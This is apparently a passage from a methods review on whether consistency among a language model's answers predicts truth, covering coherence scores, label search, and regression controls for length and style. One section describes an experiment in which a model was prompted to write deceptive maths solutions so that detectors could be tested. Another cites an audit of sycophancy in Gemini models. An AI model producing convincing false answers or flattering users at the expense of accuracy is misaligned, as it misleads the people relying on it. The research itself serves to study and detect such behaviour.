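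The number of possible answers also matters, because lucky guesses are easier when there are few options. Althoubi calculates an upper limit on AUROC for a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random. Let a be its accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly. The share of questions it knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the limit is

K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

The first term covers correct answers the model knows, which a perfect score would always rank above wrong ones. The second covers lucky guesses, which no score can separate from unlucky ones, so each lucky guess counts as half. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA questions, excluding answers that matched no option. With c = 0.25, the limit is 0.735, so its agreement AUROC of 0.605 is less poor than it looks. With the same accuracy on ten-option questions, the limit would be about 0.91, and with 1,000 possible answers it would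 be almost 1.

Agreement can be a weak predictor of correctness even when a question has many possible answers. AIME allows 1,000 answers, yet the correlation between agreement and correctness for gpt-4.1 was only 0.31. A model can also repeat a common misconception, like those in TruthfulQA, however many answers are possible. Agreement predicts correctness best when the wrong answers vary widely, as they did for Qwen3 on AIME with reasoning off, where two wrong answers matched only 10% to 14% of the time.

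A tester can measure the spread of scores and the number of options without knowing which answers are wrong, but can't measure the scatter of errors that way. The tester therefore needs a labelled sample of similar questions, answered by the same model with the same reasoning and sampling settings, before treating the model's repeated agreement as evidence of truth.

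## Does agreement across different questions predict true answers?

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, repeating the question can't expose the error. Asking different questions might, because the wrong answer could contradict the model's answers to them. Few researchers have tested this directly, and they don't all measure the same kind of agreement or use the same standard of truth.

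Cross-examination was an early form of the test. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model question another about a claim the second model had made, then judge from the answers whether the claim was correct. They expected a false claim to conflict with the model's other answers. On four sets of factual questions, this worked better than the methods they compared it with. Some of that improvement could come from the examiner's own knowledge. For example, an examiner that has learned a chemist's birth year can reject a wrong year without finding any contradiction.

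### Honest and deceptive maths solutions

Qiu and colleagues tested coherence on HARDMath, a set of difficult problems in applied mathematics. They put the problems into groups of about five on closely related topics. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to each group, as well as deceptive ones that it was told to make "incorrect but convincing". Qwen3-0.6B, a model too small to follow the mathematics, scored each group in two ways.

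Deceptive solutions had a higher total log-probability when each solution was scored separately, but honest solutions had a higher PMI, which measures how much more probable the solutions are together than separately.

Both scores depend on length, and Qiu and colleagues plot each score against length. They don't report an AUROC or the number of groups for this experiment, and they don't fit a regression on length or style. The plots therefore show the direction of the effect, but not how often PMI would pick the honest group or how much of the gap would remain after adjusting for length or style.

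The two scores are also linked for a reason unrelated to truth. A token's probability can't exceed 1, so the more probable it is when scored alone, the less log-probability it can gain from the other solutions. A token with probability 1/2 when scored alone can gain at most 1 bit, while one with probability 1/10 can gain up to 3.3 bits. The deceptive solutions were more probable when scored alone, so they had less room to gain.

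Suppose an honest group has a separate total of −1,000 bits and a deceptive group of the same length has −800. If showing the model the other solutions saves the same 10% of the bits in both groups, PMI is 100 for the honest group and only 80 for the deceptive one. Dividing PMI by the size of the separate total would show whether this effect explains the result. Without that ratio, the deceptive solutions' lower PMI may partly reflect their higher separate scores.

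Style is another possible explanation. An instruction to be convincing may change a solution's tone, layout and level of detail as well as its mathematics. Honest solutions to related problems may also share notation and headings more often than deceptive ones. Matching the groups by length would not remove these differences.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the result arises because a deceptive solution must avoid certain true statements. But each group of solutions was either all honest or all deceptive, so the scorer compared deceptive solutions only with one another. This doesn't test whether a single lie stands out among honest answers. A simpler explanation is that correct solutions to related problems tend to use the same methods, while five invented errors may have little in common.

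If a model sincerely applies the same wrong method to five related problems, the five wrong solutions will make each other more probable, and their PMI could be high. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues does not isolate such errors, because it labels answers by the instruction GPT-5 received, so an honest but unsuccessful attempt at a hard problem would still count as honest. They also caution that the signal might not detect deception that arises naturally, since the deception in their experiment was prompted.

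Qiu and colleagues also compare PMI with separate log-probability, which they call "LLM-as-a-Judge". That term usually means asking a language model whether an answer is good or correct, but here the small model only assigned probabilities to the text. Beating that score doesn't show that PMI would beat a model that read each solution and gave a verdict.

Qiu and colleagues report no test of coherence as a truth score on TruthfulQA or HotpotQA. They use GSM8K, but only to test whether searching for coherent answers makes a model more accurate.

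### Which model should do the scoring?

Coherence depends on the reference model, so Qiu and colleagues also compared three types of reference model from the Qwen3 family. Base models had only learned to predict text. Chat models had also been trained on human preferences, and reasoning models on problems with checkable answers.

Eight other models answered open-ended research questions. For each scorer, the researchers correlated the coherence of each model's answers with the model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

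Small base, reasoning and chat models gave similar results as scorers. As the scorers got larger, the link between coherence and rating changed most favourably for base models, then for reasoning models, and least favourably for chat models. Qiu and colleagues conclude that preference training weakens the link between coherence and accuracy, and that training on reasoning strengthens it again. This fits their theory that the best scorer is the one that most closely approximates the source of the correct answers.

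But LMArena ratings measure what people prefer, and voters may prefer an answer for its length, confidence or layout. A high correlation would therefore show that coherence scores match voters' preferences, which depend only partly on truth. Coherence scores also tend to favour short answers, so if highly rated models write longer ones, that alone would weaken the correlation for every type of scorer.

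There are also only eight models, so even a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94. The order of the three types is a reasonable starting point for choosing a scorer, but it is weak evidence of which scorer best separates true answers from false ones.

### Searching for labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues come closer to measuring truth because they compare their results with an answer key. They give a pretrained model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and the label is "True" or "False". Their program searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

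U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts and is usually between 20 and 50. For TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a contradiction means that two different answers to one question are both labelled true.

The search works as follows:

1. The program gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, favouring claims that share a question with one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the current labels.
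3. If the new label creates a contradiction, the program tries the consistent combinations and keeps the best one.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly decreases.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the program recover from poor starting labels. With the researchers' settings, the program has about a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. It can also return to a claim and change its label. On Llama 8B, even starting with entirely wrong labels lowered the final accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately.

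Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and tested them on new claims. They used a 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA and an 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K. The table compares the results with three alternatives.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on labels from the answer key | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| Training on labels from the search | 90.9% | 77.0% |
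| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% | 75.1% |
| CCS | 63.0% | 67.0% |

GPT-4o labelled each claim ten times, and the researchers kept the majority label. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses only logical consistency to look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. Its much lower accuracy suggests that mutual predictability contributes more than simple logical rules. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rule from their own method, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

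This is the strongest evidence that agreement among labels for different questions can track truth. Before the search, the base models were right about 60% of the time on TruthfulQA and 48% on GSM8K, so the search drew out knowledge that a single prompt did not. Its success also depended on how much the model already knew. With an 8-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, the search did moderately worse than training on the correct answers.

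### What else could the labels have followed?

Wen and colleagues don't control for length or style, and TruthfulQA's reference answers contain clues to which ones are true. Their search did better than Namjoo and colleagues' surface features (68.9%) and Chandak and colleagues' model that didn't see the questions (83%), so style alone is unlikely to explain its result. The comparison is rough because those two figures come from the binary-choice version of TruthfulQA. Style could also still have contributed, since a rule such as "answers that begin with 'No' are true" would make many labels predict each other.

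The logical rule could add another clue. If two false options are paraphrases but the program treats them as different answers, labelling one true forces it to label the other false. Paraphrases with opposite labels fit together poorly, so the labels are more consistent if the remaining option is true. Turner and Kurzeja exploited this odd-one-out clue. It can't be the main source of the result, since the search did nearly as well without the rule. Running the search on TruthfulQA-476 would test the role of negation more directly.

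Solution length might explain Wen and colleagues' GSM8K result. In Althoubi's test on MATH-500, length had an AUROC of about 0.85. Under a simple bell-curve model with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, that corresponds to about 77% accuracy, the same as the search achieved on GSM8K. Length may be less informative on Wen and colleagues' solutions, but we can't rule out this explanation without a length-only baseline.

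Their GSM8K labels also depend partly on a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked the intermediate steps against the reference solution. A solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its final answer were right. This is a closer measure of truthfulness than checking only the final number, but the labels could reflect the judge's own preferences.

An experiment on blog posts shows that mutual predictability isn't specific to truth. The model was given two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to label which one the man wrote. Training on labels from the search gave 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for the real labels and about 60% for human judges. The pattern here is in subject matter and writing style. The search can find such a pattern just as it finds truth, when the prompt names the pattern and the model has already learned it.

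Farquhar and colleagues argued that unsupervised methods often detect prominent features other than knowledge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and present mutual predictability as a way to avoid the problem. Mutual predictability rules out labels that follow no pattern familiar to the model. But whether a claim sounds like a myth is also a familiar pattern, and on a dataset of misconceptions, labels based on it would often match the truth.

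Wen and colleagues compared the search's labels with a second set that had the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors. Models performed better when prompted with the search's labels. The researchers suspect that these labels were closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in the search's labels are concentrated on claims that the model tends to misjudge, and a high agreement score won't reveal them.

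### Do more consistent models make fewer mistakes?

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested models on logically linked tasks and found a result that seems to contradict the case for consistency. In each test, a model writes something with a required property, then answers a separate prompt that checks for that property. For example, it might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" so that none of the original options is correct. It should then answer the new question with "None of the above".

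Each concept has twelve tests. Scores are corrected for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the average scores for six of the tests across ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the model writes | What it must then recognise | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | The example is valid | 0.89 |
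| An invalid example of a concept | The example is invalid | 0.67 |
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | Both are correct | 0.66 |
| A correct answer with wrong reasoning | Only the answer is correct | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Both are wrong | 0.79 |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | The reasoning is incomplete | −0.08 |

The researchers then looked at 49 medical concepts, such as seizures and triage, and 215 mistakes that clinicians had validated. For each model and concept, they calculated the share of the known mistakes that the model reproduced. They fitted a regression to predict this share from the model's consistency on the concept and its accuracy on related medical exam questions.

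More consistent models reproduced more mistakes. The coefficient on consistency was 1.116, so a rise of one standard deviation (0.21) increases the odds of a mistake by about 26%. A model with a 30% mistake rate would go up to about 35%. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about 0.07 to 2.16, after allowing for results from the same model or concept being related.

When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so there was no clear sign that a model made more mistakes on the concepts it handled more consistently. The original association comes from differences between about nine models, which may also differ in training, style and other respects.

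A user deciding which of one model's answers to trust needs a comparison within that model, and the data for this are weak. The consistency score for each model and concept is the average of the twelve tests. Given the spread of each test, that average would have a standard deviation of about 0.19 even if the twelve results were unrelated. The actual figure is 0.21, so most of the variation could be noise. The mistake rates are also noisy, because half of them rest on the equivalent of fewer than two mistakes. A real link within a model, positive or negative, could easily go undetected.

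The tests may also measure a habit of saying "yes". In all four tests of reasoning, "yes" counts as the consistent reply, so a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this habit from consistency. A model can also be marked inconsistent for a correct answer, if it tries to write incomplete reasoning, gives a full explanation by mistake, and then correctly says the reasoning is complete.

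Leaving out the incomplete-reasoning test substantially weakened the link between consistency and medical mistakes. To do well on this test, a model must write an inadequate explanation on request and then recognise it as inadequate. The test may measure how well a model follows instructions more than whether its answers to factual questions agree.

A reply can contain a medical mistake without saying anything false. In one case, a patient reported fainting and high blood sugar, and the mistake was failing to investigate the fainting and to give clear instructions for monitoring glucose at home. Longer replies have more room for such advice, so length could affect the mistake rate, and the regression doesn't control for length.

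The study is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone. It is much weaker evidence that consistent answers tend to be false, because it doesn't measure whether individual answers are true and mostly doesn't measure agreement between ordinary factual answers.

### Can a false set of answers be coherent?

Even a perfect measure of coherence could be criticised because a false account, such as a conspiracy theory, can be coherent. In reply, Qiu and colleagues rely partly on the factual text that the scorer has already learned. They also argue that stronger reasoning models should be better at finding contradictions that aren't obvious from the text itself, and that conflict with new observations and ideas has usually exposed mistaken ideologies, such as the moral defence of slavery.

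Questions on a related topic can also reveal errors. If a model dates every event in the chemist's life ten years too late, its answers to five questions about her life won't conflict with each other. But a question about the history of the prize could reveal the error, if the model answers that somebody else won outright in 1921, the year it gave for her win. The choice of questions can therefore matter as much as the formula for scoring the answers.

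The reply is weaker when the scorer has learned the falsehood too. Qiu and colleagues state a condition for the scorer to be truthful enough, which simplifies to

coherence of the true answers > average coherence of answer sets drawn from the scorer.

The true answers can form the most coherent set even if some of them aren't the most probable answers to their questions. But being better than average isn't enough to guarantee this, as this hypothetical case shows.

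| Set of answers | Number of such sets | Probability of each | Coherence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular misconception | 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| The truth | 1 | 0.30 | −1.74 |
| Other false accounts | 20 | 0.01 | −6.64 |

The probability-weighted average coherence is about −2.35 bits. The truth scores above this average, so it meets the condition, but a search for the highest coherence would still choose the misconception. Using PMI wouldn't necessarily help, because the parts of a widely repeated myth also make each other more probable.

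Qiu and colleagues do prove a lower limit on accuracy, but it applies to a method that uses labelled examples as well as coherence. With probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of labelled examples and G is −2 times the coherence of the true answers, plus about 1.44. Suppose the true answers have a coherence of −100 bits and δ is 0.05. The limit is above zero only with at least 412 labelled examples, and guaranteeing 90% accuracy would take about 41,000. The researchers suggest that the text used in pretraining can stand in for the labels when a search uses coherence alone, but they offer this as a conjecture. If the text does play that role, its misconceptions act as wrong labels.

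The results on TruthfulQA suggest that this problem has limits, because Wen and colleagues came close to the accuracy of training on the answer key even though the questions target popular misconceptions. The pretraining text may have contained corrections as well as myths, and recognising a correction among several options may be easier than producing it unprompted. The negation clue and earlier exposure to the benchmark may also have helped. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining text, but they consider the base models' poor accuracy before the search to be evidence against such exposure.

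Misconceptions that the text rarely corrects would be harder to detect, as would errors on obscure subjects, where the scorer has little to compare an answer with. Qiu and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy from pursuing coherence can be arbitrarily large when the questions concentrate on an area that pretraining barely covered. A consistent set of answers about an obscure chemist is therefore weaker evidence of truth than an equally consistent set about a famous one.

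## Can regression remove the effect of length and style?

Regression can remove the part of the link between agreement and truth that comes from measured features such as length and negation. Any feature the tester leaves out can still affect the result, and regression sometimes removes real evidence of truth along with the bias.

### The basic test

A tester fits two logistic regressions to the same labelled answers, one with a consistency score and one without. The fuller model is

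log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁C + β₂ log L + γ₁S₁ + … + γₖSₖ + u_q.

Here p is the probability that an answer has the label "true", C is its consistency score, and L is its length in tokens. S₁ to Sₖ are style features, such as the number of negations, hedges and list items. The question effect u_q is a separate adjustment for each question q, and it is higher for easier questions. The model uses the logarithm of length because ten extra tokens usually matter more in a 10-token answer than in a 500-token one. The baseline model has the same terms except β₁C.

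The left-hand side is the log-odds that an answer is true, which is 0 for a probability of 50% and about 1.39 for 80%. The coefficient β₁ is the change in log-odds when the consistency score rises by one unit and the other variables in the model stay the same. If β₁ is 0.46, a one-unit rise multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which raises a 40% chance of being true to about 51%.

To judge whether β₁ could be due to chance, the tester compares how well the two models fit. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the labels in the data, and the likelihood-ratio statistic is

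Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood with C − log-likelihood without C).

If consistency adds nothing, Λ exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples, so researchers usually treat a value above 3.84 as evidence of a real association.

With thousands of answers, even a tiny coefficient can pass this test. The tester therefore also fits the models on some questions, uses them to rank answers to other questions, and compares the AUROCs. The gain over a model that uses only length shows how much consistency helps in practice. The tester leaves the question effects out of this step because they aren't known for new questions.

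The consistency score also has to vary among answers to the same question. Semantic entropy gives all the samples on a question the same score, so a regression with a separate adjustment for each question couldn't distinguish the score's effect from that adjustment. The share of other samples that agree with a particular answer can be used because it can vary within a question. Cross-question consistency gives one score to a whole set of answers, so the tester needs several sets of answers to the same group of related questions, and q stands for the group.

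### An example with 400 answers

Suppose a tester has one answer to each of 400 unrelated questions, so there are no question effects to estimate. Half the answers are short and half are long, and each is either consistent or inconsistent with the model's related answers. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Answers | Number | True, if consistency adds nothing | True, if a 10-point gap survives |
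|---|---|---|---|
| Short, consistent | 160 | 128 (80%) | 128 (80%) |
| Short, inconsistent | 40 | 32 (80%) | 28 (70%) |
| Long, consistent | 40 | 16 (40%) | 20 (50%) |
| Long, inconsistent | 160 | 64 (40%) | 64 (40%) |
| All consistent | 200 | 144 (72%) | 148 (74%) |
| All inconsistent | 200 | 96 (48%) | 92 (46%) |

If consistent and inconsistent answers of the same length are equally likely to be true, consistent answers are still true 72% of the time overall and inconsistent ones 48%. This gap arises only because most consistent answers are short, and short answers are true more often.

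In the other version, the overall gap is 28 points, but it is 10 points among answers of the same length. The next table shows what the regressions would give if length is coded as short or long. The AUROCs are for new answers that follow the same proportions.

| Result | Consistency adds nothing | A 10-point gap survives |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ without length in the model | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| β₁ with length in the model | 0 | 0.46 |
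| Λ without length | 24.3 | 33.2 |
| Λ with length | 0 | 3.0 |
| AUROC of length alone | 0.708 | 0.688 |
| AUROC of length and consistency | 0.708 | 0.704 |

The two versions look similar when the regression omits length, and both appear to provide overwhelming evidence for consistency. Adding length reduces β₁ to zero in one version and to 0.46 in the other.

Even the real 10-point gap gives a Λ of only 3.0, below the usual threshold. The tester would need a little over 1,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study with a few hundred answers could therefore miss a moderate effect of consistency, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that agreement measures only length. Adding consistency also raises AUROC by less than 0.02, because length already provides much of the predictive power.

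### Comparing a new score with a simpler one

Answer length is a strong baseline. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 scores on question-answering datasets. With results averaged over several judge models, answer length ranked among the best three scores 31% of the time. Semantic entropy over repeated answers did so only 12.5% of the time, but a version that adjusts probabilities for length reached 56%.

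The researchers also looked for the labelling method that most favoured each score. This raised the figures for answer length from 31% to 56% and for perplexity from 12.5% to 44%. As in Santilli and colleagues' tests, the choice of labels changed how competitive length appeared to be.

Differences between judges can also hide a small gain. When Ielanskyi and colleagues used one judge model, the standard deviation of a score's AUROC could reach 0.04, more than twice the gain in the 400-answer example. Using four judges roughly halved this deviation. Two scores tested on the same labels share some of this error, so the difference between their AUROCs may vary less than either AUROC does. Still, a tester who reports a gain of 0.02 should check that it appears with more than one judge.

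The same kind of comparison works with baselines other than length. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their own answers from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. The researchers started with a logistic regression that predicted correctness from confidence alone, added one other rating, and measured the change in McFadden's pseudo-R²:

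pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood with no predictors).

This measure is 0 when the predictors don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Adding effort raised it by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones. For comparison, adding consistency to length in the 10-point version of the example would raise the measure only from 0.103 to 0.109.

How the ratings were combined also mattered. Gradient boosting, which learns how much weight to give each rating, raised average AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 over confidence alone, depending on the group of models and the difficulty of the tasks. A plain average of the ratings lowered it by 0.07 to 0.12. Similarly, a tester who combines consistency, length and style into one score without fitting the weights could wrongly conclude that consistency is useless, when the poor result came from how the three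 were combined.

These ratings are a model's reports about itself, not measurements of agreement between its answers. The baseline also omits length. A model may report more effort after writing a long answer, so effort could improve on confidence partly because it reflects length. Adding length to the baseline would test this.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Partial correlation is a simpler control. It measures the correlation between x and y after removing the straight-line effect of a third quantity, z, from both:

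r(xy given z) = [r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)].

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used regression to study two small judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-2, a very small model, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people rated each response from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times.

For Qwen, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings was 0.340. Length had a correlation of 0.159 with the human ratings and −0.108 with Qwen's scores. Controlling for length gives a partial correlation of 0.364. The correlation rises because people rated longer responses slightly higher while Qwen scored them slightly lower, which had reduced the original correlation. For LLaMA, controlling for length lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.275 to 0.265.

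Length therefore explained little of the disagreement between judges and people. LLaMA also gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. Their scores still correlated only modestly with people's, which shows that a judge can be consistent without being reliable. But the partial correlations compare the judges' scores with human ratings of quality, and don't test whether consistency predicts truth. The experiment would be poorly suited to that test anyway, because the judges almost always repeated their scores, leaving a regression little variation in consistency to use.

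*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* applies a related correction to the uncertainty score itself. It fits a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtracts the prediction:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − (α × length + β).

The residual from the regression shows whether an answer is more or less uncertain than is typical for its length. In translation, where length had little to do with quality, using the residual improved how well whole-answer probability identified poor translations. The gain was 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the quality measure, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

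For maths and summarisation, the researchers fitted another line to predict quality from length and used it to add the real trend back into the uncertainty score. On GSM8K, longer solutions were less often correct, so this step raised their uncertainty. The full correction improved perplexity by 0.09 and mean token entropy by 0.08. But it both removes the original effect of length and adds length back as evidence about correctness, so these gains don't show that perplexity without length became a better predictor.

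The correction hardly changed the agreement score, which compares the wording of repeated answers to one question. The average improvement was about zero on GSM8K and at most 0.03 on any task. Of the scores tested, this one had the weakest trend with length, so there was little to remove. This is some evidence that agreement doesn't only measure length, though it covers only self-consistency and a linear trend.

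A residual can also keep some information about length. In the version of the 400-answer example where consistency adds nothing, a tester could score consistent answers 1 and inconsistent ones 0, then subtract the average score for each length. The residuals would be uncorrelated with truth, as they should be. But their AUROC would be about 0.56, because long consistent answers get a different residual from short consistent ones, so ranking by residual still separates answers by length. The tester can avoid this by comparing the two regressions or by calculating the AUROC separately for answers of similar length.

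Rankings of chatbots use a similar control, called style control. When a judge picks the better of two answers, A and B, a regression can include the differences in their length and formatting:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × formatting difference.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) applied style control, which discounts length and formatting, to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts in which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. They trained two versions of the same base model, one on chat prompts with rewards based on human preferences and one on maths problems with rewards for correct answers. The chat version won 79.4% of its comparisons and the maths version 64.2%. With style control, the figures were 77.0% and 62.8%, so the gap shrank only from 15.2 points to 14.2.

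But the chat and maths versions were almost equally accurate on the maths benchmark MATH-500, at 79.2% and 79.8% respectively. Style control therefore left a large difference in the judge's preferences without a matching difference in maths accuracy, so removing length and formatting from a preference score doesn't make it a measure of truth.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Question effects remove everything that all answers to a question share, including the question's difficulty and topic. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to study the length of the reasoning that models write before answering. Ten models each made 16 attempts at 300 competition maths problems and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

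The researchers took the length of each attempt and subtracted the average length for that question. They did the same with correctness, scored as 1 or 0, and correlated the two sets of differences. Suppose two attempts at an easy question are 1,000 and 2,000 characters long, and two at a hard one are 9,000 and 10,000. The differences from the average are −500 and 500 for both questions, so the extra writing the hard question needs does not affect the correlation.

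On both benchmarks, the shorter attempts at a question were more often correct for most models. A mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates question effects along with the effect of length, gave the same sign wherever the simpler correlation was statistically significant. Because length predicts correctness even when the question stays the same, a test of agreement needs to include both length and question effects.

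Some influences, such as temperature, still vary within a question. Most of the models made their 16 attempts at four temperature settings, from 0.3 to 1.0. If a higher temperature makes reasoning both longer and less accurate, it could explain part of the correlation. Adding temperature to the regression would be a simple way to check this.

The calculation also has to leave out questions on which all 16 attempts were right or all were wrong, since correctness doesn't vary there. This is a serious loss for a test of agreement, because it excludes questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, which are the errors that make agreement misleading. Testers should report how many questions they left out and how high agreement was on them, alongside the results for the rest.

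The mixed-effects model keeps these questions but usually assumes that the question effects are unrelated to the other predictors. Easy questions tend to get more consistent answers, so the coefficient for consistency can include some of the effect of difficulty. Adding each question's average consistency as another predictor separates the two effects.

Feng and colleagues also measured style features, such as the amount of motivational language in the reasoning, and found no link with accuracy that held across models. Even a plausible predictor, the share of the text spent checking earlier steps, went with lower accuracy for most models but higher accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on maths. A regression that pools several models and gives each style feature one coefficient would average over such differences, so it is safer to fit each model separately and look for results that recur.

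### What the regression leaves out

A gap that survives adjustment for length may still come from question difficulty. The surviving 10 points in the 400-answer example could arise this way even if consistency told us nothing about truth:

| Answers | True on easy questions | True on hard questions | Share on easy questions | True overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, consistent | 90% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
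| Short, inconsistent | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Long, consistent | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Long, inconsistent | 70% | 30% | 25% | 40% |

When answers have the same length and the questions are equally difficult, consistent and inconsistent answers are equally likely to be true. Consistent answers are true more often overall because a larger share of them are to easy questions. A tester with only one answer per question can't estimate question effects, and can only approximate difficulty with a measure such as human difficulty ratings or the accuracy of other models.

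The regression can also go wrong if it assumes the wrong shape for the effect of length. Suppose there are 100 short, 100 medium and 100 long answers. Medium answers are true 80% of the time and consistent 80% of the time, while short and long ones are true 40% of the time and consistent 20% of the time. Within each length, consistency is unrelated to truth. But across all 300 answers, 67% of the consistent ones are true, compared with 44% of the inconsistent ones.

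If the three lengths are evenly spaced on a log scale, a straight-line term for log length won't reduce this gap at all, because truth rises and then falls by the same amount. This pattern might occur if many very short answers are guesses and many very long ones are confused. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* acknowledges that a straight line may be inadequate for multi-step reasoning. Testers can allow for curves by dividing length into bands or using splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces.

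A single coefficient can also hide large differences between types of question. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, using 350 prompts in seven categories and three sets of instructions. When users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, the share of responses that resisted fell by 10 points between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, averaged over all the instructions. With no special instructions, it fell by 29 points. The average fell less because the other instructions pushed nearly all responses to the maximum.

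Length could also have a weak effect overall but a strong one in a single category. The regression would then remove too little of the effect of length in that category and too much elsewhere. Letting the length coefficient differ by category solves this if each category has enough answers.

### Too little independent data

A tester needs some short, inconsistent answers and some long, consistent ones to separate the effect of consistency from that of length. The 400-answer example has 40 of each. If it had only 10 of each, with 190 in each of the other two groups, the uncertainty in β₁ would be about 1.8 times as large, and the tester would need more than three times as many answers to get the same precision. If it had none of either, no regression could separate the two effects. If length is a continuous number, the software may still print a coefficient, but that coefficient comes from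 extending a line into a range with no data.

Answers to the same question are not independent evidence either. Suppose the 400 answers are ten samples on each of 40 questions, and the correlation in correctness between samples on the same question is 0.5. For a consistency score that is the same for all ten samples, the data are worth about as much as

400 / [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5] ≈ 73

independent answers. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test would treat them as 400 and make chance results look convincing. Cross-question consistency has the same problem, because 400 answers in sets of five give only 80 consistency scores.

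Tiwari estimated uncertainty by resampling the 300 responses individually, although each question had three responses. Resampling whole questions would have accounted for the similarity between those responses and might have given wider intervals. Answers to the same question also have to stay together when the tester holds out data to calculate the AUROC. Otherwise, the regression may learn features of a question from one answer and appear to predict another.

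Repeated data don't always change the result. Keough had 8,830 responses, including reruns that gave some combinations of prompt, model and instructions five times the weight of others. Counting each combination once changed the average sycophancy score for responses given without special instructions only from 2.21 to 2.22. But repeated data can leave an average unchanged and still make its uncertainty look too small, so a tester should check both.

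### Errors that length doesn't explain

Adding length to the regression can help when the labels are biased by length. If word-overlap labels wrongly mark long answers as false, as Santilli and colleagues found, the length coefficient absorbs much of that error. The estimate for consistency may then improve, although the length coefficient no longer measures how often long answers are true.

Regression helps much less if the labelling errors are related to consistency itself. In Keough's audit, one judge model scored sycophancy and truthfulness in the same call. More sycophantic responses also got worse truthfulness scores (a correlation of 0.40). Keough treats this as a pattern within one judge, not as independent evidence about facts, partly because 94% of responses had the best possible truthfulness score. Santilli and colleagues' warning about using one model both to score and label answers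 also applies here, and controlling for length wouldn't remove the shared errors.

Checking the judge against people only helps if the check covers the output that the regression uses. On 73 responses, Keough's judge agreed well with people on whether a response refused or complied (kappa 0.78), but the correlation between its sycophancy scores and theirs was only 0.23. The panel was small and not independent, since it included the author and three family members, but the results show that a judge can agree well with people on one kind of label and poorly on another.

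### When length is part of the evidence

Controlling for length is a mistake if length reflects the knowledge or error the tester wants to detect. Feng and colleagues found that long reasoning often contains failed attempts, and that the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors more reliably than length did. They then removed failed attempts from reasoning that had led to wrong answers and had the models continue from that point. For DeepSeek R1, removing the last failed attempt raised the share of correct answers from 9.7% to 23.8%, and removing the first failed attempt raised it from 20.9% to 29.4%. The gains might be smaller for reasoning in general, because the researchers chose only cases that had ended in error.

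Some of the extra length was therefore a sign of a real problem. If failed attempts also make a model's answers less consistent, adjusting for length will make consistency look less informative than it is.

In the version of the 400-answer example where consistency adds nothing, length could be either a confounder or, as with the chemist's birth year, a mediator between knowledge and agreement. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict which answers are true, because length predicts this just as well as consistency and is easier to measure. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether agreement reflects truthfulness, but the regression can't distinguish the two cases, because the coefficient on consistency is zero in both.

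## What happens when length or style is changed on purpose?

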